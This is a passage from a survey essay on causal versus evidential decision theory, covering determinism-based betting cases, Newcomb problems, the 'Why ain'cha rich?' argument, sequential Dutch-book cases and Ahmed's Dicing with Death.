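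She can't hold both credences fixed either. That would make d equal to a + b and e equal to a, so the second row would add up to 2a + b + f. Since the row must add up to 1, a could be at most one half. But a would also be her credence in D, which is more than one half. Elga adapts this argument from Toby Solomon. The result is awkward for causalists, since this agent can affect neither the laws nor the past.

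A causalist must therefore give up one of the two verdicts or stop using suppositional theories. Elga doesn't say which. Hardly anyone gives up the first verdict, although Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that our choices influence the laws, on a deflationary view of laws.

### Letting the past vary

A causal decision theorist can give up the second verdict by adopting Cian Dorr's (2016) account of counterfactuals. Unlike Lewis, who lets the laws vary, Dorr keeps them fixed and lets the past vary only in its microscopic details, so that visible history stays the same.

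In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara discusses one of Dorr's examples, in which a philosopher named Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. Lewis's account has the seemingly absurd implication that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

With Dorr's counterfactuals, CDT recommends affirming a law one believes. It also recommends Bet 2 in Betting on the Past, because the past would have been different if Alice had taken Bet 1. It still recommends taking two boxes in the standard Newcomb problem, since the money in the box belongs to visible history. In Elga's second case, it recommends that the agent raise her hand, and so one-box. Elga suggests that a causalist could accept this because the agent's values are so eccentric.

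But similar cases cause trouble for this theory too. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is sure of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. She must endorse or deny that it was. On Dorr's account, the past would have been different if she had chosen differently, so she does no worse by denying what she firmly believes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gets a similar result by changing Alice's bet. Ahmed's proposition P concerned the past state of the world together with the actual laws, while Kment's concerns the laws together with the actual past state. If the laws stay fixed, the truth of Kment's proposition doesn't vary with Alice's choice, and Bet 1 dominates again.

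### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Alice knows that she can't win or lose $10, but Ahmed argued that a causalist isn't entitled to ignore those outcomes. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose a theory on which she ignores them. For each option, the agent sets aside every dependency hypothesis on which taking that option would break a law. She rescales her credences in the remaining hypotheses to add up to 1, and then calculates as Lewis would.

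Alice could win $10 on Bet 1 only if P were true and a law failed, so she sets aside the possibility that P is true when she values Bet 1, which makes the bet worth −$1. For the same reason, she sets aside the possibility that P is false when she values Bet 2, which makes that bet worth $1. In the standard Newcomb problem, she knows of no law that rules out any of the four outcomes, so she sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

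Sandgren and Williamson defend this by arguing that some true counterfactuals are irrelevant to deliberation. It may be true that Alice would win $10 if she took Bet 1. But if she can get the money only in a world with different laws of nature, betting in the hope of getting it is wishful thinking.

Ahmed objects that an agent who follows a theory of this kind will one-box in every Newcomb problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time can be described as a 99% chance of a predictor who is certain to be right and a 1% chance of one who is certain to be wrong. In each case, two of the four outcomes are impossible, and an agent who leaves them out values both options exactly as an evidentialist does. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is certain to be right" is not a dependency hypothesis. This seems correct, because it doesn't specify what is in the box and so doesn't determine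 what each choice would bring about.

Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break a law before she sets it aside. They find certainty, high confidence and knowledge all defensible as standards. Suppose Alice is only 99% sure that P determines her choice. If the standard is certainty, she should now take Bet 1. If it is high confidence or knowledge, she may still take Bet 2. The certainty standard is open to Ahmed's earlier argument that a tiny chance of error shouldn't reverse a decision.

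Kment has a counterexample that doesn't depend on the standard. Alice is certain of determinism, and P is again the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that she doesn't raise her arm. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads, and she doesn't know how it landed. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her arm makes it certain that P is false, so she wins only with heads, at a probability of 0.4. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins with tails, at a probability of 0.6. But the laws permit her to win or lose with either choice, so Sandgren and Williamson's theory leaves nothing out. With P at credence p, it values raising her arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, so it recommends raising her arm, which is the worse bet.

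Their theory also needs repair to handle Betting on the Laws, where Alice doesn't know what the laws determine and so has nothing to leave out. Williamson and Sandgren offer two options. One uses "impossible worlds", in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but Alice does what they exclude. If she had denied L in such a world, L would still have been true and she would have been wrong. The other is to treat the bet as being about the laws of *this* world, which would remain the laws of this world whatever she did. With either repair, CDT recommends affirming L.

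### Kment's hybrid

Kment thinks that causal beliefs matter because they tell an agent which facts to hold fixed. She should never give weight to a possibility in which a fact she can't affect is different, including facts about the past and the laws of nature. Sometimes those facts rule out an option, which leaves the agent nothing to evaluate. So she should value each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect.

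If she is certain that those facts determine her choice, this assumption amounts to assuming that she takes the option, and Kment's theory gives the same values as EDT. If she is certain that they leave both options open, the theory gives the same values as CDT. Otherwise the value is a weighted average of the EDT and CDT values.

Alice therefore takes Bet 2, and wins Kment's bet on the coin 60% of the time. In Betting on the Laws she normally affirms L, but Kment describes an exception. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that L is true and determines that she denies it, 0.1 that L is true and determines that she affirms it, and 0.3 that L is false and the laws leave her choice open. Affirming L is compatible with the last two possibilities, so its value is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. Denying L is compatible with the first and the last, so its value is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. She should therefore deny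 L even though she is 70% confident of it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many readers won't.

On this theory, the answer to the standard Newcomb problem depends on how confident the agent is that something determines her choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks it equally likely that the million is there or not. If she is sure that nothing determines her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is sure that something does, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

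Suppose she is equally inclined towards either option and has a 10% credence that her choice is determined. Kment's formula then values one-boxing at about $526,000 and two-boxing at about $475,000. If her inclinations stay equal, the formula favours one-boxing whenever that credence is above roughly 0.2%. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly, so Kment concedes a great deal to Ahmed. For the soft determinists to whom Ahmed addressed his argument, Kment's theory agrees with EDT in every decision.

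Kment admits that the values jump. They stay at $500,000 and $501,000 as the agent comes to believe that the past gives one option a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and they change only when she becomes certain that the past determines her choice. Kment defends this on the grounds that the agent's credence about the box, given that an option is compatible with the facts, jumps at the same point. That explains the jump, but someone who thinks that so small a difference shouldn't matter will also object to the credences that produce it.

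### Denying that Alice has a decision to make

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce argues that Betting on the Past isn't a genuine Newcomb problem. If the past and the laws determine that Alice takes Bet 2, she couldn't have taken Bet 1, and so couldn't have done better. Joyce allows that some decisions are still possible under determinism. Someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella can consider both rain and no rain, because neither settles what she will do. But Alice's winnings depend on a proposition that does settle what she will do, and in deliberating about that proposition she is only trying to find out what she will do.

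According to Kment, Joyce also considers an agent who has some doubt about determinism. The agent should ignore the possibility that determinism is true, because she would then have no choice to make, and evaluate the bets assuming it is false. Bet 1 then pays more, so she should take it.

Kment tests this reasoning with another pair of bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Ignoring the possibility that determinism is true is terrible advice here, because it leads an agent who is almost certain of determinism to risk $1,000,000 to win $1.

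Sandgren and Williamson object that two people can need different advice about the same deterministic bet. In their example, the first option loses $100 if Q is true and wins $200 if R is true, and Q and R each determine that the agent takes that option. The second option wins $100 if a third proposition is true, and that proposition determines that she takes the second option. Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Surely Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, but decision theory can't advise them if neither has a decision to make.

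### Changing what the agent holds fixed

Elga also mentions that an agent could suppose an option differently in different decisions. She could hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws, and the past fixed when she bets on the past. But it is difficult to say in general which she should hold fixed in a given decision.

McNamara develops a theory of this kind from the way context affects ordinary counterfactuals. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. We naturally say that you would have won if you had accepted, holding fixed how the coin landed. But if I had tossed a different coin, you might have lost. McNamara suggests that each context raises a question, and that we hold its answer fixed if the supposed act has no causal influence on it.

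In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so the agent takes both boxes. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so she affirms L. Betting on the Past is harder because Alice can ask two different questions. If she asks only whether P is true, Bet 1 dominates. But she could also ask whether her deterministic theory is true, and consider P only if it isn't. If the theory is true, Bet 2 wins $1 and Bet 1 loses $1. If she is 99% confident in the theory, Bet 2 is worth at least $0.89 and Bet 1 at most −$0.89.

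McNamara thinks Bet 2 is clearly right and adds rules for combining competing questions so that the theory recommends it. A causalist who prefers Bet 1 could presumably ask for different rules. Dmitri Gallow (2022) also revises the account of counterfactuals, and McNamara groups the revised account with those based on causal models.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts both verdicts that Elga finds incompatible, and questions the assumption that the agent uses the same credences in both cases. As in the psychopath button case, the causal value of an option can change as the agent becomes more confident that she will take it. In Fusco's example, a good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. If you are 75% confident that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. But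 as you ride the bus to Secaucus, you become confident that the money is there, and by the time you arrive you are glad you went. Fusco permits either choice, because each looks best to someone who is certain of having made it.

Fusco applies this to Elga's cases. As the agent raises her hand to endorse D, she becomes confident that the laws and the past determined that she would. As she keeps it down in the other case, she becomes confident of the opposite. So by the time she acts, her credences differ between the two cases, while Elga's inequalities concern a single set of credences. If someone offered her both bets at once, their payoffs would add up, and keeping her hand down would dominate only if T were larger than the prize for being right about D. Otherwise she would no longer face a Newcomb problem, and a causalist could recommend either option.

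But a shift in credences doesn't seem to be enough. As long as the agent holds H fixed, d equals a + b, and denying D beats endorsing it by b + f whatever her credences are. She would favour endorsing D only if she stopped holding H fixed in the first case but still held it fixed in the second. She would then be changing how she supposes an option as well as what she believes, and Fusco would need something like McNamara's theory to explain why.

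The table compares the recommendations. Joyce's recommendations are for an agent who has some doubt about determinism. His recommendation about the laws follows from the reasoning that Kment attributes to him.

| Theory | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Standard Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Bet 2 | Affirm | One box |
| CDT with small miracles | Bet 1 | Deny | Two boxes |
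| CDT with impossible worlds | Bet 1 | Affirm | Two boxes |
| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | Bet 2 | Affirm | Two boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson, with either repair | Bet 2 | Affirm | Two boxes |
| Kment | Bet 2 | Usually affirm | Depends on her credence that her choice is determined |
| Joyce | Bet 1 | Deny | Two boxes |
| McNamara | Bet 2 | Affirm | Two boxes |
| Fusco | Bet 1 | May affirm | Two boxes |

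Anyone who shares Schwarz's doubts about Betting on the Past has a simpler option than most of these. If Bet 1 is no worse a choice than two-boxing, a causalist needs to repair only her advice about the laws, and she can do that by allowing impossible worlds, without changing her decision rule. She avoids Elga's proof because she can give some probability to combinations that the proof sets at zero, such as H and D with her hand down. But she needs a theory of counterfactuals that includes impossibilities, and many people will still find her advice in Betting on the Past self-defeating.

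### Whether these theories are still causal

Ahmed's objection to leaving out outcomes that can't accompany the agent's choice applies to these repairs too. He thinks CDT, by its nature, gives weight even to situations that the agent is certain aren't actual, so a theory that drops them is no longer causal.

Sandgren and Williamson answer that they drop an outcome because the agent believes, before she supposes anything, that the laws forbid it, and not because the choice is evidence against it. She then compares her options causally, by what they would bring about.

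In discussing Betting on the Laws, Ahmed states a test that he thinks any causal theory must pass. The test pairs each world in which the agent chooses A with every world in which she chooses B that matches it in all the particular facts her choice doesn't affect. If the A-world is at least as good in every pair, it must be rational for her to choose A over B. Here A is denying L and B is affirming it. Two possible worlds with the same past and different choices can't both obey L, so denying L is never worse. A theory that passes the test must therefore permit her to deny L. Williamson and Sandgren accept the test but add impossible worlds, including some with the same past and the same laws in which she denies L and is wrong. Denying L is then sometimes worse, so the test doesn't apply.

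It isn't obvious that a causalist should care about causing good outcomes in the strict sense. In another of Kment's examples, you and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either will improve the world tomorrow. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will have caused the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press. Your choice should depend on whether the world would be better if you pressed, which is a question about counterfactual dependence.

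Whether causal beliefs have a special role in choice also depends little on the name. In Newcomb's problem, Sandgren and Williamson's agent takes both boxes because she believes she can't affect what is in them, while an evidentialist with the same credences and values takes only one.

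## Average winnings and sequences of bets

Most of these revised causal theories still recommend taking both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem, so they remain open to the oldest complaint against two-boxing, that two-boxers end up with less money than one-boxers.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis gave this complaint its name, and Ahmed endorses it. As Ahmed and Price (2011) state the argument in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing, and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option. On the figures used earlier, one-boxing pays an average of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

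Causalists accept these averages but attribute them to the predictor. He fills the opaque box for nearly every one-boxer, who then chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and leaves it empty for nearly every two-boxer, who chooses between nothing and $1,000. Given the same box contents, the two-boxers would have averaged only $10,000 by taking one box, and the one-boxers would have averaged $991,000 by taking both. Causalists agree that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction would make someone richer, but they hold that by the time of the choice it is too late to affect what is in the opaque box.

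In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells compares the predictor to an observer who fills the box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both, the one-boxers get rich, but nobody would credit their wealth to good decisions. Newcomb's predictor might similarly scan people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

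The comparison isn't exact. People who know their eye color learn nothing about the box from their choice, so even EDT tells them to take both. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the choice is the agent's best evidence about the box. Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best whatever the box contains, but says this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists merely have an intuition that such facts matter, and keep it even though people who act on it do consistently worse.

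### A bet on baseball

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turned the argument against EDT with a bet on a baseball game:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If an evidentialist hears that she will win, she expects to win $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in both cases.

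A causalist knows that her bet has no effect on the game. If she is evenly undecided between the two bets when she hears the prediction, she remains 90% confident that the Yankees will win, so she bets on them. People who always bet on the Yankees average 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a bet. People who always bet on the Red Sox average 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

Ahmed and Price draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone could coherently believe in backward causation to object that the example is subtly incoherent. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. When the agent bets, she already knows what the predictor said. Red Sox bettors win more than Yankees bettors among people told they will win, and lose less among people told they will lose. Yankees bettors do better on average only because 90% of them are told they will win, compared with 10% of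 Red Sox bettors. So, given her evidence, the agent can't foresee that she would do better by betting on the Yankees.

This closely resembles what causalists say about Newcomb's problem. They say that one-boxers come out ahead overall only because most of them get a full box, and that two-boxers do better both among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones. Ahmed can treat the cases differently because he compares people who have the same information, and the bettor has heard her prediction while the agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside the box.

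Schwarz, in *Why ain’cha rich?*, proposes instead to compare people who face all the same relevant facts outside their control. He imagines a dinner at which the host offers causalists a five-star menu and evidentialists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this hardly supports their theory. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify comparing only people with the same box contents without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but he thinks the same is true of Ahmed's comparison, because Ahmed judges a decision rule by the returns an agent should expect given her evidence and her choice, which is EDT's own standard.

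Schwarz seems to be right about this. Average winnings aren't neutral evidence, because we have to choose whose winnings to compare. If both boxes were transparent, people disposed to take only one would usually find the million, while evidentialists and causalists would take both and get $1,000. Ahmed doesn't count this against EDT, because someone looking at an empty box can't foresee winning a million. His reply is reasonable, but it shows that he doesn't trust raw averages either.

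A causalist could look for her own connection between wealth and rationality, as a character in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* does. The character first suggests that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over the long run of situations that someone making that choice should expect. One-boxing is irrational by this test. But suppose a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects a chooser not to pick. People who pick either door average $20 and would have averaged $80 with the other, so both choices are irrational by her test. She eventually concludes that rational people are those who *create* more wealth in the long run, even if they don't end up with more of it.

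### When evidentialists end up poorer

Wells thinks that average winnings are good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and describes a case of this kind in which evidentialists do worse. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it sounds absurd, but a predictor has already guessed whether she will, and has set a light according to the guess and the contents:

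| | He expects her to take it for free | He expects her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Light on | On or off at random |
| Invoice | On or off at random | Light off |

She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

A causalist looks and then takes the box for free, since buying it would cost her $3,000 and gain her nothing. She averages 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000.

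An evidentialist who looked would buy the box. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box guarantees that it holds the check, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free is worth about $2,667, because there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free guarantees the invoice, for a loss of $4,000, while buying it is worth about −$3,667. People who look and then buy average −$2,000. The evidentialist foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, which leaves her with an average of −$1,000. She can't blame the predictor for her losses, because the coin alone determines what is in the box.

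In a 2020 reply, Ahmed objects that the two agents do not start in equivalent situations. The evidentialist expects to follow EDT after seeing the light and the causalist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about the box in front of them, so Ahmed's own argument fails if such differences make a comparison unfair.

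Weatherson also has a case that avoids Ahmed's objection. An agent sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has foreseen her strategy, then guesses how it landed. She receives these amounts:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
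| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly, which gives her 44. But the demon can then always tell from her answer how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 on heads and averages 42. On Gallow's version of CDT, the agent says "Up" on tails too, so the demon learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random. She averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

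Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, evidentialists would win more on average than followers of Gallow's theory. But the agent can win that prize only on heads, where the theories agree, and its size is irrelevant to her choice on tails, where they disagree. It would be odd if the prize's size determined which theory was right.

### Newcomb Insurance

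According to Weirich, Ahmed thinks the causalist's main argument, that two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, depends on a "could-have-done-better" principle. On this principle, it is irrational to choose an option that you know makes you worse off, in your situation, than some identifiable alternative would. Ahmed argues that causalists can't accept this principle, because they violate it when they make two choices in a row.

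In his case, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. After she has taken one box or both, but before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives the combined payoffs:

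| | He expected one-boxing | He expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, then bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, then bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is confident by the time she bets that the prediction was right, so she bets that it was. A causalist foresees this when she chooses between the boxes. If p is her credence that the predictor expected one-boxing, one-boxing is worth $125p − $75(1 − p), and two-boxing is worth $25. So if p is below one half, she two-boxes and gets $25. She knows that she would have had $75 if she had one-boxed and bet that the prediction was wrong.

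An evidentialist who one-boxes and bets that the prediction was right can expect about $125. She too could have had $50 more by two-boxing and betting that the prediction was wrong. But this is no objection to her choices, because she never accepted the principle.

Weirich replies that a causalist can accept the principle for single choices and reject it for sequences, because an agent directly controls only the act she is choosing now. When she chooses between the boxes, she can't also settle how she will bet, so we should judge her sequence by judging each act in it. This is fair, but it weakens Wells's case against EDT. The evidentialist who pays not to see the light also makes the best choice available at each stage by her own standard, and she looks foolish only when we add up the results.

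Schwarz thinks a causalist should do better than $25. She should look for a stable choice, meaning one that still seems best when she is confident of making it, and take the best one if there are several. If she is confident that she will one-box, she expects the $100 to be there, so one-boxing is worth $125 and two-boxing $25. If she is confident that she will two-box, one-boxing is worth −$75 and two-boxing $25. Both choices are stable, but one-boxing is better, so she one-boxes and gets $125, as an evidentialist does. She still violates the principle for sequences, so she needs Weirich's reply as well.

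### Psycho Insurance

In another of Ahmed's cases, a causalist seems to accept a certain loss. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press, and wins her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that he was right, which wins $0.50 if he was and loses $1.50 if he wasn't. She thinks he is right more than 75% of the time, so the bet looks favourable. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, lists the four possible plans:

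| | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows that she will bet. If she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press, pressing has the higher causal value. She therefore presses, bets and loses $0.50 whatever he predicted, when she could have kept her money by doing nothing. Ahmed calls this a "diachronic Dutch Book", a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. If she is less than 50% confident, she doesn't press, but she would have been $0.50 better off, whatever he predicted, by pressing and not betting.

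Weirich again replies that the causalist should judge the individual acts rather than the sequence. That reply seems harder to accept when the sequence guarantees a loss and the agent can foresee it.

Schwarz's reply is more convincing here. Suppose the agent starts 70% confident that the predictor expected her to press. As in the psychopath button case, her confidence should shift as she deliberates. If she becomes confident that she won't press, she will expect to win $0.50 on the bet. Pressing would then cost her $0.50 overall, so not pressing is a stable choice. Deciding to press also seems stable, but she loses $0.50 by it. Remaining evenly undecided is stable too, with an expected value of zero. A causalist who takes the best stable choice doesn't press, and so avoids the loss.

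Some causalists allow any stable choice, so they may have to allow the loss, though Schwarz isn't sure even of this. If the agent is certain that the predictor expected her to press, perhaps she would still believe this if she didn't press. She would then refuse the bet and lose nothing, so pressing wouldn't be stable.

The rule of taking the best stable choice brings causalists closer to Ahmed. Schwarz observes that one stable choice is better than another because it brings better news about the agent's options. A causalist who follows this rule uses causal reasoning to find the stable choices and then picks the one with the best news. She still takes both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem, because one-boxing isn't stable there.

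### Dicing with Death

Weirich's distinction between acts and sequences does not help when there is only one choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a single choice in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money in expectation. Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) describes another, in which the agent's life is at stake.

Death tells you that he will look for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. He has already picked the city by predicting where you will be, and he is nearly always right. If you go to the other city, you survive. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a coin to decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will accept, but not how the coin will land. Accepting therefore cuts your risk of death from nearly 1 to 1/2.

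In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu works through Ahmed's argument with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. If p is your credence that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo has a causal value of 10p and staying in Damascus has a causal value of 10(1 − p). Paying to let a coin choose the city is worth 5 minus the fee. At least one of the cities is always worth 5 or more, so CDT never recommends the coin. For an evidentialist, either city is worth almost nothing and the coin is worth almost 5.

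Looking for a stable choice doesn't help. If you are confident that you will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and vice versa. If you are confident that you will toss the coin, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so you would rather pick a city and save the fee. In a reply to Ahmed's article, also titled *Dicing with death*, Schwarz points out that if Death can't foresee where an undecided person will end up, you can stay undecided and survive half the time without paying the fee. If he can, staying undecided is hopeless too, and nothing you can do is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward, and suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or that it may need a further rule for ranking unstable choices, which would favour the coin.

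In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use Ahmed's case to argue for functional decision theory. An agent who follows this theory considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output, including in any copy that Death runs to predict her.

To defend the causalist who refuses to buy the coin, Lu compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of the penalties he faces, and you have a gadget that picks the direction of your kick at random but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches your movements before he dives. You should use the gadget, as CDT recommends, because it stops him from predicting your kick. In the second, he picks a side when you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then only scar your hand, and that people want to buy the coin because they confuse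 Death with the goalkeeper who is still watching.

This may explain some people's reaction to the coin, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Even with his eyes closed, the goalkeeper stops 99% of ordinary kicks but only half of the random ones. Someone who wants to buy the coin will probably want to use the gadget too.
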